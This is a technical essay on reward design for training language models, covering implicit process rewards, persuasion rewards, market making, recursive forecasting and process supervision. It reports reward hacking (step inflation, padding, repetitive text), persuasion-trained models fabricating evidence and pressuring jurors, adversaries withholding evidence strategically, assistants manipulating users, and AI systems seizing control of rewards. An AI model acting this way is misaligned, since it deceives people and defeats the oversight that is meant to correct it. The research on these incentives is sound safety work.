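Some methods divide an estimate of the outcome among the steps instead of using independent step scores. PRIME is the best-known example. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), it learns its step rewards from outcome labels alone, keeps updating them during training, and combines them with the actual outcome reward.

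The method uses two language models, a reward model and a fixed reference model. The reward for a step is

β log (probability of the step under the reward model / probability under the reference model),

where β sets the scale. The probability of a whole solution is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so the logarithms add up to

β log (probability of the solution under the reward model / probability under the reference model).

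Developers train the reward model so that the sum of its step scores predicts whether the solution is right. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) uses the same sum to predict which of two attempts is better. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) tested several ways of training on the sum, including one that needs only a right-or-wrong label for each solution.

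Suppose β = 1 and the total reward represents the log-odds of a right answer. If the reward model assigns the first of two steps three times the reference model's probability for that step, and the second step half the reference model's probability, the first step earns ln 3 ≈ 1.099 and the second earns ln 0.5 ≈ −0.693. The total is ln 1.5, which corresponds to odds of 1.5 to 1, or a 60% chance of being right.

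These rewards are changes in a potential, the log-ratio for the text so far. But the last step doesn't subtract the final potential, so the total reward is the outcome plus a learned estimate of the outcome. Padding increases the total only if it raises that estimate. Errors in the final estimate don't cancel, which is a good reason to keep updating the reward model. If the policy learns to raise the estimate with wrong answers, those answers become new training examples for the reward model.

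Outcome labels directly determine only the total reward, so the reward model can divide it among the steps in different ways. Similarly, a forecaster who receives only the final score has no particular reason to be honest before then. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, found signs of this problem in beam search, where the program must compare unfinished solutions. With 100 samples per problem, the best accuracy on 500 MATH problems was 47.5% when their own version of the log-ratio model guided the search and 58.1% when an ORM did. By contrast, *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* found that extra training on step labels brought no improvement, but it tested the models on choosing among finished solutions.

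### Linking each step to the outcome by the chain rule

Zhang and colleagues propose a different division, which they call Conditional Reward Modeling (CRM). Their reward model estimates h(t), the probability that step t makes a right answer unreachable, given that no earlier step has done so. By the chain rule of probability, the chance that the solution is still on track after step t is

S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t)).

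The reward for step t is log(1 − h(t)), which equals log S(t) − log S(t − 1). If the four steps of the dice solution have error probabilities h(t) of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0, the rewards are 0, −0.105, −0.223 and 0. They add up to −0.329, the logarithm of S(4) = 0.72. The reward model learns from the final answer and from a label for the first error, so it gets some supervision on both the total and how the total is divided among the steps.

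Zhang and colleagues derive these rewards from potential-based shaping and cite its guarantee, but the final potential remains, as it does in PRIME. When they train without checking answers, log S(T) is the entire reward, so there is no separate outcome reward whose best policies the shaping could preserve.

Maximizing the average of a logarithm is also different from maximizing accuracy. Suppose the reward model's ratings are accurate, and one policy always writes solutions rated 50% likely to be right. Another writes solutions rated at 99% four times out of five and at 1% the rest of the time. The second policy is right 79% of the time, but its average reward is −0.93, compared with −0.69 for the first. The logarithm penalizes obvious failures so heavily that a policy can earn a higher average reward by writing solutions that are hard to judge. Zhang and colleagues don't report this happening.

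The experiments trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B without checking its final answers. CRM was much more robust than an ordinary PRM trained on the same data. With the PRM, the reward rose quickly while accuracy fell, and the responses filled up with repeated phrases. With CRM, both the reward and accuracy kept improving.

They also varied the formula and the reward model separately, which makes this the most informative of these studies about what causes failures. The table gives the average accuracy on six benchmarks, calculated from their results.

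| Reward model | Sum of the scores | Sum of the scores' logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PRM | 36.9% | 35.3% |
| CRM, with 1 − h(t) as the score | 36.8% | 48.5% |

The results suggest that both the rule and the scorer mattered, since changing only one was not enough. Taking logarithms makes every reward zero or negative, which removes the reward for padding, but the ordinary PRM still failed. The CRM model also failed when its scores were simply added up.

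Responses became very short in both mixed combinations. This makes sense for the ordinary PRM with logarithms, where an extra step can never raise the total reward. It is harder to explain for the sum of 1 − h(t), which should favor more steps because 1 − h(t) is never negative. The two combinations also have identical accuracy on four of the six benchmarks, so the figures may come from models that had barely changed, or one set may contain an error.

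CRM also did better than training on right answers alone, averaging 48.5% against 43.7%. Part of this gap comes from the 2024 AIME, where the model trained with CRM answered 13 of the 30 questions correctly and the other model answered 9. Adding right answers to CRM raised the average only slightly, to 49.7%, and lowered the AIME score to 10.

### Using the scorer only to find the first error

A PRM's exact scores are hard to interpret, but people can usually agree on where a solution first goes wrong. *Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a PRM only to find that point, which it takes to be the first step that scores below 0.8. If the final answer is right, the whole solution gets a credit of 1, whatever the PRM's scores. If the final answer is wrong, the text before the first error gets 0.5 and the rest gets 0. The training program then subtracts the group's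 average credit.

Suppose every failed attempt at the dice problem contains the slip in step 3, halfway through the text. The average credit of a failed attempt is then 0.25, and the multipliers are as follows.

| Successful attempts | Right solutions | Failed solutions, before the error | Failed solutions, from the error on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 8 | +0.281 | −0.219 | −0.719 |
| 1 of 8 | +0.656 | +0.156 | −0.344 |
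| None | | +0.250 | −0.250 |

On an easy problem, training still discourages the correct steps of a failed solution, though less than the wrong ones. For models already trained to follow instructions, Liu and colleagues recommend setting any negative multiplier on steps before the error to zero, so that the penalty begins only at the error. On a problem where every attempt fails, ordinary GRPO provides no learning signal, but this method still separates the good steps from the bad ones.

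In a sample of 3,000 failed solutions, 88% began with at least one correct step, and the first error came about a third of the way through on average. Liu and colleagues also looked at 30 competition questions. On 8 of them, a model failed in all 32 of its attempts but succeeded at least once when it continued from the correct part of a failed solution. However, they allowed 32 continuations from each correct beginning, so the model had many more chances than in its original attempts.

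Even this limited use of a PRM led to step inflation. The total reward for a failed solution is 0.5 however long its correct part is, but the credit for each piece of text depends on whether it comes before the error. If a long step contains a mistake near its end, the whole step gets 0. By splitting it into several short steps, the model can get 0.5 for the steps before the mistake. A perfect PRM would also locate the error this precisely and reward the split.

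Liu and colleagues reduced the problem by not rewarding the last part of the correct text. This part is as long as the question, a length they chose because it worked best. Short steps added just before the error then mostly fall into the unrewarded part. With the same PRM, this change greatly reduced the number of steps, which confirms that the inflation came mainly from the reward rule. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the method still depends on how the model divides its work into steps.

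With this correction, the method averaged higher accuracy than GRPO across eight mathematics benchmarks. It scored 35.4% against GRPO's 33.7% with a 4-billion-parameter base model, 38.0% against 36.6% with an 8-billion-parameter base model, and 44.8% against 42.9% with a 4-billion-parameter model already trained to follow instructions. Adding the average PRM score to the outcome reward instead did worse than GRPO on all three models, with 31.8%, 35.2% and 39.8%.

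## Paying for changes in a judge's belief when the truth is unavailable

A market scoring rule can't reward anyone until the outcome is known. For some questions the outcome comes too late to be useful, or never comes, so a developer might use a judge's belief instead. The judge can be a person or another model.

### What the payments add up to

Suppose a judge's belief in a statement starts at p₀ and ends at p_T. A developer could pay pₜ − pₜ₋₁ for each step's change toward a chosen answer, for a total of p_T − p₀. Or the developer could wait for the judge's final belief, treat it as the true probability, and pay for each step's expected improvement in the logarithmic score. The total is then D(p_T‖p₀), the divergence of the judge's final belief from the initial one. The table compares these totals with ordinary improvement payments for a judge who starts at 0.5.

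| Judge's final belief | Scored against the truth, statement true | Scored against the truth, statement false | Scored against the judge's final belief | Change toward "true" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.683 | −3.912 | 0.637 | +0.49 |
| 0.90 | 0.588 | −1.609 | 0.368 | +0.40 |
| 0.10 | −1.609 | 0.588 | 0.368 | −0.40 |
| 0.01 | −3.912 | 0.683 | 0.637 | −0.49 |

Convincing the judge that a false statement is 99% likely to be true earns a total reward of −3.912 when rewards are calculated using the truth, but 0.637 or 0.49 under the other two rules. The step rewards telescope under all three rules, but an error in the judge's final belief doesn't cancel.

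An imperfect judge can still reward honesty more than lying. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) distinguishes random mistakes from mistakes that a model can learn to predict. If a judge approves 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, and its errors are random, a right answer still has the higher expected reward. But if the judge always gets one recognizable kind of question wrong, a model that learns the pattern gets more reward by answering those questions incorrectly.

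### Models rewarded for persuasion

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained models with rewards based on the change in a judge's belief. Their games use records of criminal trials held in London between 1674 and 1913. A small Qwen model plays the prosecutor and has three turns to persuade a juror, played by a larger model. The prosecutor's reward is the juror's final probability of conviction minus the initial probability, plus a small amount for following the format. Each case comes with a fixed list of evidence, so an auditing model can identify claims that the prosecutor made up.

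Training made the prosecutors much more persuasive. With a juror whose belief started at 0.1, the average change in belief rose from 0.49 to 0.86 for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for an 8-billion-parameter one. Fabrications rose from about one per game to more than six. After training, the smaller model used false information in 73% of games against a neutral juror and in nearly all games against the stubborn one. The models also fabricated more when trying to sell a house or give nutrition advice, tasks they had not trained on.

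The reward favored both honest and dishonest strategies. In 8,800 games, after adjusting for the case and the setup, the strategies most strongly associated with large changes in belief included false information, misrepresentation and pressure on the juror, but also some legitimate ones, such as logical argument. Some of the fabrications were also unintentional. When Wei and colleagues asked models whether their own made-up claims were true, the models accepted some of them, and they became worse at recognizing fabrications as training went on.

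Training the models to detect fabrications did not reliably make them more honest. The best compromise between persuasion and honesty came from combining instructions about acceptable strategies, a few honest demonstrations and a penalty for misconduct. The penalty relied on an auditor that could compare claims with the list of evidence, and many questions have no such list.

Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, reward the change in a simulated listener's belief after every turn. They ask the listener three yes-or-no questions, such as whether it is becoming more open to the proposal, and calculate a belief B between −1 and 1 from the probabilities of its answers. The step rewards add up to half the total change in belief, (B_T − B₀)/2. They point out that this reward does not generally preserve the best policy, because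 the final belief B_T depends on how the conversation ends.

They therefore add a larger reward for the listener's decision, from +3 for acceptance to −3 for rejection. The step rewards are weighted by 0.5, so differences in belief can change the total reward by at most 0.5 between two endings, while different decisions change it by at least 2. The trained model won full acceptance in 52.5% of 120 new scenarios, compared with 35.8% for the best version trained without step rewards. The decision reward keeps the model from improving the listener's mood without asking for a commitment. It doesn't discourage false arguments, because the decision, like the belief, comes from the listener.

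### AI safety via market making

If one persuader misleads a judge, paying another might correct the mistake. Grace's *How to buy a truth from a liar* proposes paying an informant for evidence that changes the listener's mind. The listener could use the evidence but deny that it changed their mind, so Grace suggests that listeners commit to acting or betting on their stated beliefs.

*AI safety via market making* (Hubinger, 2020) turns a similar idea into a training method with a human judge and two models, a *predictor* and an *adversary*. For a yes-or-no question, it works as follows.

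1. The predictor reads the question and any arguments so far, and predicts the probability pₜ that the human will give to "yes" at the end.
2. The adversary, which can also query the predictor, writes an argument meant to change this prediction as much as possible.
3. The predictor reads the argument and makes a new prediction, pₜ₊₁. The adversary then writes another argument, and so on until the predictions stop changing or the exchange reaches a limit.
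4. The human reads all the arguments and gives a final probability, p*.

Each prediction receives its logarithmic score against p*, and each argument earns |pₜ₊₁ − pₜ|, the size of the change it caused. After training, the developer keeps the predictor and discards the adversary.

The adversary acts like a trader who can influence the event. If shares in "yes" cost $0.50 and an argument will raise the probability to 0.8, a trader can spend $100 on 200 shares, present the argument, and expect to receive $160. If the price stays the same, that suggests no available argument would change it. The predictor's answer should then be what the human would believe after hearing every relevant argument.

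Honesty depends on rewarding the adversary for changes in a prediction of the human's *final* belief. Suppose a lie would raise the human's belief from 0.5 to 0.9, and a rebuttal would bring it back to 0.5. A good predictor accounts for the rebuttal and stays at 0.5, so the lie gets no reward. If the prediction rises to 0.9 instead, the rebuttal gets a reward of 0.4. To make lies easier to expose, Hubinger would save a copy of the adversary with each argument, so that later arguments can use evidence from questioning the copy or inspecting its internal workings.

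The adversary's rewards don't telescope, because it earns as much for lowering the prediction as for raising it. A change from 0.5 to 0.9 and back earns 0.8. An adversary that plans ahead can also earn more by releasing evidence slowly, an objection that Paul Christiano had raised to Grace's proposal. Suppose the prediction starts at 0.5 and is equally likely to end at 0 or 1. Settling the question at once earns 0.5. If each piece of evidence is instead equally likely to move the prediction up or down by 0.1, reaching 0 or 1 takes 25 pieces on average, so the adversary earns 2.5 on average.

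Hubinger therefore requires myopic credit, where the adversary optimizes only its current argument. He considers this an advantage for safety because a developer would only have to check whether a model plans ahead at all, which should be easier than checking how far ahead it plans.

### What the judge has to be able to do

Hubinger acknowledges that the method fails if some false argument convinces people more than any true one, even after they hear every counterargument. Commenters on the proposal raised further problems.

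One drawback of market making is that the judge has to reach the right conclusion from the arguments alone. Suppose the question is the sum of 1,024 numbers and the judge can add only two at a time. If two models debate the answer, they can keep halving the part of the list they disagree about, reaching a single number in about ten rounds. In market making, the judge would need to see about a thousand additions.

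Hubinger replied that the adversary could cite the predictor's own answers. For a list with one number, the adversary can expose any wrong prediction by pointing to the number, so the predictor learns to sum these lists correctly. For a longer list, the adversary can cite the predictions for the two halves and add them. By induction, the predictor learns the right sum for lists of every length, and the judge never has to add more than two numbers.

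This requires the judge to trust predictions that nobody has checked, and the commenter pointed out that wrong ones could support each other. The predictor's claim that 2 + 5 = 8 would justify 8 − 5 = 2, which would justify 2 + 5 = 8. With sums, the judge can avoid this by requiring every argument to rest on shorter lists, but many other questions have no obvious simpler cases.

Another objection is that the adversary can earn more when the predictor doesn't give the right answer. Suppose the models can see a very large number of coins, and the judge, who can look at only a few, has to estimate how many landed heads. The judge counts the heads seen so far and adds half the number of unseen coins, so each coin the adversary reveals changes the estimate by 0.5. If the predictor always gave the true count, the adversary would earn nothing. It earns more by revealing random coins, but the predictor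 then learns to forecast the judge's estimate, which is based on only those few coins.

Hubinger answered that a properly myopic adversary would treat the predictor as fixed and ignore how its own behavior affects the predictor's training. Ordinary training on immediate rewards doesn't guarantee this myopia. He suggested also inspecting the models' internal reasoning during training, but said it was still unknown whether that would work.

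The predictions may also never settle if there is always another argument that changes the judge's mind. Or they may settle on a wrong answer, for example because the first argument persuades the judge to stop reading.

### Tests with language models

*From Competition to Coordination* (Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues, 2025) tested market making with 16 language models from the GPT, Qwen and Llama families. One copy of a model acted as the market maker and another copy as the trader. The market maker answered a question with a judgment, made up of a claim, its reasoning and a probability. The trader then wrote one sentence to change that probability as much as possible. The exchange ended after ten judgments, or once the last three probabilities were within 0.2 of one another. The study compared the accuracy of the last judgment with that of the first.

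| Test | GPT models | Qwen models | Llama models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | +2.7 | +6.1 | +5.0 |
| Everyday dilemmas (Scruples) | +1.2 | +6.1 | +1.1 |
| General knowledge (CommonsenseQA 2.0) | +1.0 | +6.7 | +0.9 |
| Moral intuitions (ETHICS) | +1.8 | +6.1 | +0.7 |
| Justice (ETHICS) | −1.0 | +10.0 | −0.9 |

The figures are average changes in percentage points. The changes varied widely between models, from a gain of 20.1 points to a loss of 3.5. Accuracy fell in 22 of the 80 combinations of model and test.

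This shows that exchanging arguments often helps, but it provides little evidence about the incentives. The models received instructions but no rewards, so they couldn't learn that lying could increase their reward. The prompt also told the trader not to make up information, and Gho and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed good faith. The market maker gave its own opinion instead of predicting a human's final belief. Comparing the last judgment with the first also can't separate the effect of the trader's arguments from the effect of answering again.

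The earlier *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making*, Holmes's project for a 2024 course, had the same limitation. It showed that language models could play the roles but did not include the training. Wei and colleagues did train on changes in belief, but their prosecutor faced no opponent that could earn a reward by exposing its fabrications. These experiments therefore do not test the central claim of market making, that rewarding rebuttals prevents lies from earning a net reward.

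### Paying experts for their reasons

Srinivasan, Karger and colleagues (2025), in *Tell Me Why*, keep the judge but score the judge's belief against the truth. In their *deliberation mechanism*, experts arrive one at a time, see all earlier reports, and give a supervisor their own estimate and, if they choose, their reasons. The supervisor then reports an updated estimate to the operator. Once the outcome is known, the operator pays each expert

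a × [score of the supervisor's new estimate − score of the previous one],

where the score is logarithmic and a scales the payment. An expert who misleads the supervisor expects to lose money. The supervisor receives the score of every estimate, minus the score of the opening one, and so does best to report each estimate honestly.

Reasons help because experts often rely on the same information. If two experts both raise their estimates after reading the same article, the supervisor should count the article only once. Suppose the correlation between any two experts' clues is 0.5, and each expert has half as much new information as the one before. In the mechanism's mathematical model, three experts who give reasons provide 1.75 times as much evidence as one expert, while three who give only estimates provide 1.5 times as much.

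But experts have no incentive to explain themselves. A supervisor who trusts an expert copies the expert's estimate either way, so writing out the reasons only adds effort. The supervisor therefore has to commit to ignoring any report without reasons, so that such a report earns nothing. Without that commitment, the supervisor would be tempted to use an unexplained estimate, because it can still be useful. The operator also has to make a, the multiplier on the score improvement, large enough for the expected payment to cover the effort. If an expert expects to improve the score by 0.082 and the effort costs 1, a must be above about 12.2.

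Under these conditions, Srinivasan and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists in which everyone reports honestly and every expert gives reasons. An expert who misreports an estimate expects to earn strictly less. The guarantee for reasons is weaker, because an expert could give false reasons that support the same estimate and earn the same payment. Adding a share of the supervisor's later scores to each expert's payment fixes this, since only true reasons help later experts as much as possible. Each expert reports only once, so experts can't profit from bluffing the way returning traders can.

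Srinivasan and colleagues also outline a version for questions whose answer never becomes known. The supervisor and operator are the same person, and after each report the process ends with a small fixed probability. The operator's last estimate then replaces the truth, so if all payments are scaled equally, they add up to the divergence in the first table. The operator would pay as much for a confidently wrong final estimate as for a right one. The argument for honesty is that the final estimate usually comes long after any one expert's report, when others have had time to correct it. This works only if enough later experts are honest and well informed.

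### Letting the evidence settle the question

Hossain, Andrade and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence Markets*, replace the truth with a collection of evidence that anyone can inspect. Their main example is a market on which of several language models is best at a task, where traders contribute test questions with answers. Traders can also report a belief. Their payment is

β(Rₜ) ln qₜ − β(Rₜ₋₁) ln qₜ₋₁,

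where qₜ is the new probability of the winning option, Rₜ is the quality of all the evidence so far, and β falls as that quality rises. As with the time-based weights that Ban proposed, each report's score keeps a single weight, so the payments telescope. With n options and equal opening probabilities, the operator can lose at most β(R₀) ln n.

Because log probabilities are negative, a trader can profit from evidence without changing the estimate. If two options are at 0.5 each and new evidence lowers β from 1 to 0.9, the trader earns 0.1 × 0.693 = 0.069. If the options are instead at 0.9 and 0.1, a trader who agrees with the estimate expects to earn only 0.033 from the same reduction in β.

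If the true answer will become known, traders do best to submit all their evidence. Otherwise, the market closes after K pieces of evidence and picks the winner by a weighted lottery, in which options with more supporting evidence have better chances. A trader could then withhold evidence to influence the result. Hossain and colleagues prove that withholding changes the trader's own forecast of the result by at most

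(pieces the trader holds) / (τK),

where τ controls how random the lottery is, and the change is the sum of the changes in all the options' probabilities. A trader with 10 of 100 pieces can cause a change of at most 0.1 when τ = 1. Doubling τ halves this limit, but it also makes the lottery less informative. With two options and all the evidence on one side, that option wins 73% of the time when τ = 1 and 62% when τ = 2.

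Hossain and colleagues reply that the operator can use the evidence directly and ignore the lottery's result. Their guarantee assumes that traders can withhold evidence but not fabricate it. To catch fabrications, they propose using a language model as a checker and letting traders stake money to dispute its decisions.

### Valuing information in light of what comes later

True information can mislead when someone leaves out the context. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2026), in *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets*, give an example where a buyer thinks an event has a 10% chance and a seller knows two relevant facts. The first fact alone would raise the buyer's estimate to 40%, but both together would raise it only to 20%.

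If the buyer pays for the improvement in logarithmic score that they expect right after seeing the information, the first fact alone earns the seller 0.311 and both facts together earn 0.044, so the seller reveals only the first. Given both facts, moving the buyer's belief from 10% to 40% lowers their expected score by 0.047.

The *Recursive Inspection Protocol* lets a buyer get advice about information before buying it. A language model inspects the offers on the buyer's behalf and can ask the market for information about those offers, then for information about that information, down to a fixed depth. It decides on the deepest purchases first and remembers what it has bought when it makes later decisions. Suppose one seller offers the fact that raw legumes are toxic, and another that boiling removes the toxins. A buyer who used the second fact only to assess the first, and then forgot it,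 might avoid legumes altogether instead of boiling them.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that an ideally rational buyer who has not yet seen the offers expects to do at least as well with this protocol as with any other in which decisions depend only on purchased information. The theorem covers the buyer's choices and does not guarantee that sellers will be honest.

A second mechanism in the same paper deals with sellers' incentives and extends market making beyond yes-or-no forecasts. Copies of a model take turns adding information until adding more would bring no copy an expected gain. The evaluator records the best decision after each addition. At the end, it uses everything learned to estimate how much each addition improved the decision, and pays that amount minus the cost of the information. In the example, a copy that reveals only the first fact receives −0.047, and one that adds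 the second receives +0.092. The payments total 0.044, the value of both facts together.

In equilibrium, the first copy gives the most valuable information that no later copy can profitably rebut, and the others add nothing. The first copy can still leave out the truth if defending it costs too much. Suppose a true claim has a misleading rebuttal that costs little to make, and answering the rebuttal costs 100. If the answer is worth less than that, no copy will provide it, so the first copy won't make the true claim. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh hope to prove a limit on how much an evaluator can lose this way.

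### Recursive forecasting

Sometimes the truth becomes known too late to reward the model that made the forecast. *Recursive forecasting* (Arun, 2026), a proposal from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, considers a model that cares only about rewards it receives soon after answering. If graders can judge its long-term forecasts only by how good they look, the model may write impressive reasoning instead of trying to be accurate.

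Arun proposes dividing a long forecast into short ones. For an election in November, the model makes forecasts in August, September and October. The developer scores August's forecast against September's, September's against October's, and October's against the result. The October forecaster scores best by being honest, so the September forecaster scores best by predicting an honest October forecast, and the same reasoning applies to August.

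Temporal difference learning, a standard method in reinforcement learning, also trains each estimate to match the next one. The rewards differ from improvement payments, which score every estimate against the same outcome. With a Brier-style penalty, forecasts of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9 for an event that happens receive

−(0.6 − 0.7)² − (0.7 − 0.9)² − (0.9 − 1)² = −0.06.

Improvement payments starting from an estimate of 0.5 would total 0.24, and that total would depend only on the last forecast. In recursive forecasting, every gap between successive forecasts affects the total, so the method needs myopic credit. Suppose a model forecast 0.5 in September and news in October raises its belief to 0.9. With myopic credit, the model cares only about October's reward and reports 0.9. If it instead maximizes the sum of both months' rewards, it reports 0.7, understating the news to make its September forecast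 look better. This lowers its total expected penalty from 0.25 to 0.17.

The final comparison with the truth is essential. Without it, the model could forecast 0.3 every month, whatever happened, and receive a perfect score.

Errors can also build up along the chain. Suppose the model's unbiased estimate is 0.6, but an optimistic bias adds 0.05 to every forecast. The October forecast is 0.65. The September forecast, which predicts October's, is 0.70, and the August forecast, which predicts September's, is 0.75. August's forecast is off by 0.15, but each comparison shows an error of only 0.05. With rewards for improvement, errors in the earlier estimates would cancel. Arun expects training to correct such biases because each one lowers a reward, but they can build up more in longer chains.

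The model must also believe that the developer will carry out the later comparisons, and the developer must still control the rewards when the result arrives. If the model expects other AI systems to have seized control of them by then, it may forecast whatever those systems would reward. Someone could also tamper with the measurement of the result, or the forecast could help bring about the event it predicts. Arun therefore recommends the method for events that will be settled while developers are still firmly in control, and advises against training other models to achieve good forecasts, since they might learn to manipulate the measurements.

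## Process supervision meant to change outcome incentives

Preserving outcome incentives is useful only if the outcome reward favors the behavior that a developer wants. Some researchers argue that it often doesn't, and that developers should reward the process in order to change which policies are best. The argument has four premises:

1. Outcome rewards reinforce right answers even when the steps leading to them are unsound.
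2. Bad steps matter even when the outcome scores well.
3. People or programs can judge steps well enough to reward them.
4. The written steps affect the model's answer.

### Right answers from unsound steps

Uesato and colleagues ran the first thorough comparison of process and outcome feedback for language models in 2022, using GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. In one especially bad case, the model trained only on final answers reached the right answer through flawed reasoning. Asked how many face masks someone uses in two days, it wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied 6 by 2 and got 12.

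The table shows five of their models. In each case, a reward model helped choose among 96 solutions to each problem. The reward model was a process reward model (PRM) in the last row and an outcome reward model (ORM) in the others.

| Training | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a reasoning error |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards for right answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Rewards from an ORM | 13.8% | 5.5% |
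| Imitating written solutions | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation, then rewards from an ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then rewards from a PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Uesato and colleagues report reducing reasoning errors from 14.0% to 3.4%. The 14.0% comes from another team's larger model, which had only a few worked examples in its prompt, so the difference doesn't measure the effect of process feedback. The 3.4% is also uncertain, since it would be 0% if errors counted only when both raters found them and 6.8% if one rater was enough.

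In the study, low error rates required process feedback or a reward model that imitated it. The ORM learned only from whether final answers were right, yet its scores agreed with human step labels 85% of the time and with outcome labels only 77%. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the ORM could recognize a correct step more easily than it could work out the answer. The ORM was therefore often wrong about the outcome, but its errors probably helped because they favored sound steps. The researchers caution that this may not happen outside mathematics.

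In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) sorted a 4-billion-parameter model's solutions that reached the right answer through flawed reasoning into six types. One type is numerical coincidence, such as simplifying 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the sixes. Another is the "miracle step", where the right result appears after a derivation that doesn't lead to it. The model may have memorized some of these answers. When it had to answer without reasoning, the right answer was among its 64 most likely answers for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% for the other types.

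Stronger models made such errors too. On 32 problems that the small model had only solved by flawed reasoning, 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers had flawed reasoning, as did 12 of o4-mini's 25. The team chose these problems because models are prone to flawed reasoning on them, so the rates would be lower on ordinary problems. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) also found that three leading models with similar final-answer accuracy differed widely in how often they gave a valid proof.

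The main objection is that outcome rewards do encourage sound reasoning, because it succeeds more often. Suppose half of a model's attempts use sound reasoning and 90% of those reach the right answer, compared with 30% of the unsound half. The average reward is 0.6, so sound attempts get an average multiplier of +0.3 and unsound ones −0.3. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) supports this with a theorem and experiments that count a solution as successful only if its answer and reasoning are both correct. By this measure, outcome training improved the models whether they had one attempt at each problem or as many as 1,024.

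This pressure disappears when unsound reasoning succeeds as often as sound reasoning, for example because the model remembers the answer. If sound and unsound attempts are both right 90% of the time, both get an average multiplier of zero. Outcome rewards can therefore improve reasoning overall without removing a shortcut that reliably gives the right answer.

### Bad steps behind good scores

An unsound step may not matter to someone who needs only the answer. Uesato and colleagues recommend outcome feedback when a reliable and complete measure of success exists. For example, a program can optimize a computer chip's layout for power use and area, but judging each design decision would take detailed expert knowledge. A student, however, needs a correct explanation, and a reader may not be able to trust an answer without seeing its sources.

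When the measure is incomplete, a harmful plan can score well. Uesato and colleagues describe an assistant trained to maximize users' total satisfaction. It could influence users to want things that are easier to provide, so that they report more satisfaction. If the developer instead rewards each action only for how good it seems, the assistant gets no reward for the satisfaction its manipulation later produces.

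A developer could also keep the outcome reward and penalize manipulation. But this works only for manipulation that someone can detect, and a series of harmless-looking actions may have a large combined effect. Mathematics is a poor place to test this concern because bad steps usually make a right answer less likely, while in other fields bad behavior may raise the outcome score.

### Judging the steps

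The best-known evidence that people can teach a model to judge reasoning steps comes from Lightman and colleagues, who trained a process-supervised reward model (PRM) on human ratings of solutions by a model based on GPT-4. They mainly showed raters wrong solutions that the current PRM had rated highly. These were the most informative because the PRM had missed at least one mistake in each. The finished PRM scored each solution by multiplying its estimates of the probability that each step was correct. Using these scores, it picked right answers to 78.2% of the competition-style test problems. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions to each, the PRM chose a right answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for an outcome-supervised reward model (ORM) and 61.3% for a majority vote.

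In a smaller experiment, Lightman and colleagues trained reward models on identical solutions with three kinds of labels. Labels from the large PRM for each step worked best, followed by a single label from the large PRM for each whole solution. Labels based only on the final answer worked worst. This method also marks solutions as correct when they reach the right answer through bad reasoning.

These experiments tested selection among finished solutions. Lightman and colleagues did not use reinforcement learning to improve the model that wrote the solutions, so the model could not learn to exploit the PRM. They also graded the selected solutions by their final answers, so the results show that step labels help find right answers but do not show that the chosen reasoning was sound.

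A model can exploit a learned judge, as happened when developers added up the scores from a process reward model (PRM). *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that a PRM brings back the weaknesses that developers avoided by checking answers with a program. In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026), for example, step rewards led a model to write correct sentences that added no information, so the researchers had to penalize sentences that closely resembled earlier ones.

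One solution is to check steps with a program. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* checks whether each operation meets a specification derived from its declared input and output types. *VeriLogic* (2026) rewards checked logical proofs separately from the final answer, although it doesn't verify every sentence of the reasoning. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses the proof checker Lean to label steps, then trains a model on these labels to judge proofs written in ordinary language. Lean's labels are more reliable than another model's, but the trained model can still make mistakes.

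Another solution is to give the judge specific criteria for each problem. Mang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write such criteria, then trained a small reward model to score whole solutions against them from 0 to 10. This model was better than an existing PRM at detecting right answers with flawed reasoning, scoring 0.69 to the PRM's 0.38 on a scale where 1 is perfect detection. However, 17.6% of the solutions it gave full marks were flawed.

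They then replaced the outcome reward with this score. Miracle steps fell from 175 to 50. With 1,024 attempts at each problem from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, the share of problems with at least one solution that had a correct answer and sound reasoning rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. Errors that didn't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, which the team attributes to longer derivations. Gemini also judged the results, but human checks found no sign that it favored the new model. The reward was a single score for the whole solution, so the improvement came from changing what the reward measured, not from rewarding individual steps.

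Rewarding each step can be more precise than giving the whole solution one score, which treats all of its steps alike. In a sample of 1,000 solutions, *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that 18.2% of the steps in solutions with right answers were wrong, and 49.9% of the steps in solutions with wrong answers were correct. Scoring the steps separately raised both accuracy and the rate of faithful reasoning.

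### Whether the written steps affect the answer

Rewarding sound steps might only teach a model to write a convincing explanation for an answer it has already chosen. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested how much a model's answers depend on its written reasoning. They cut the reasoning off at every point, made the model answer immediately, and compared the probability of its eventual answer with that answer's probability after the full reasoning. If the two were nearly equal throughout, the model had effectively decided before it began to reason. They also removed the answer from the reasoning and asked a second model to work it out, once with the question and once without. If both attempts gave the same answer, they considered the reasoning sufficient.

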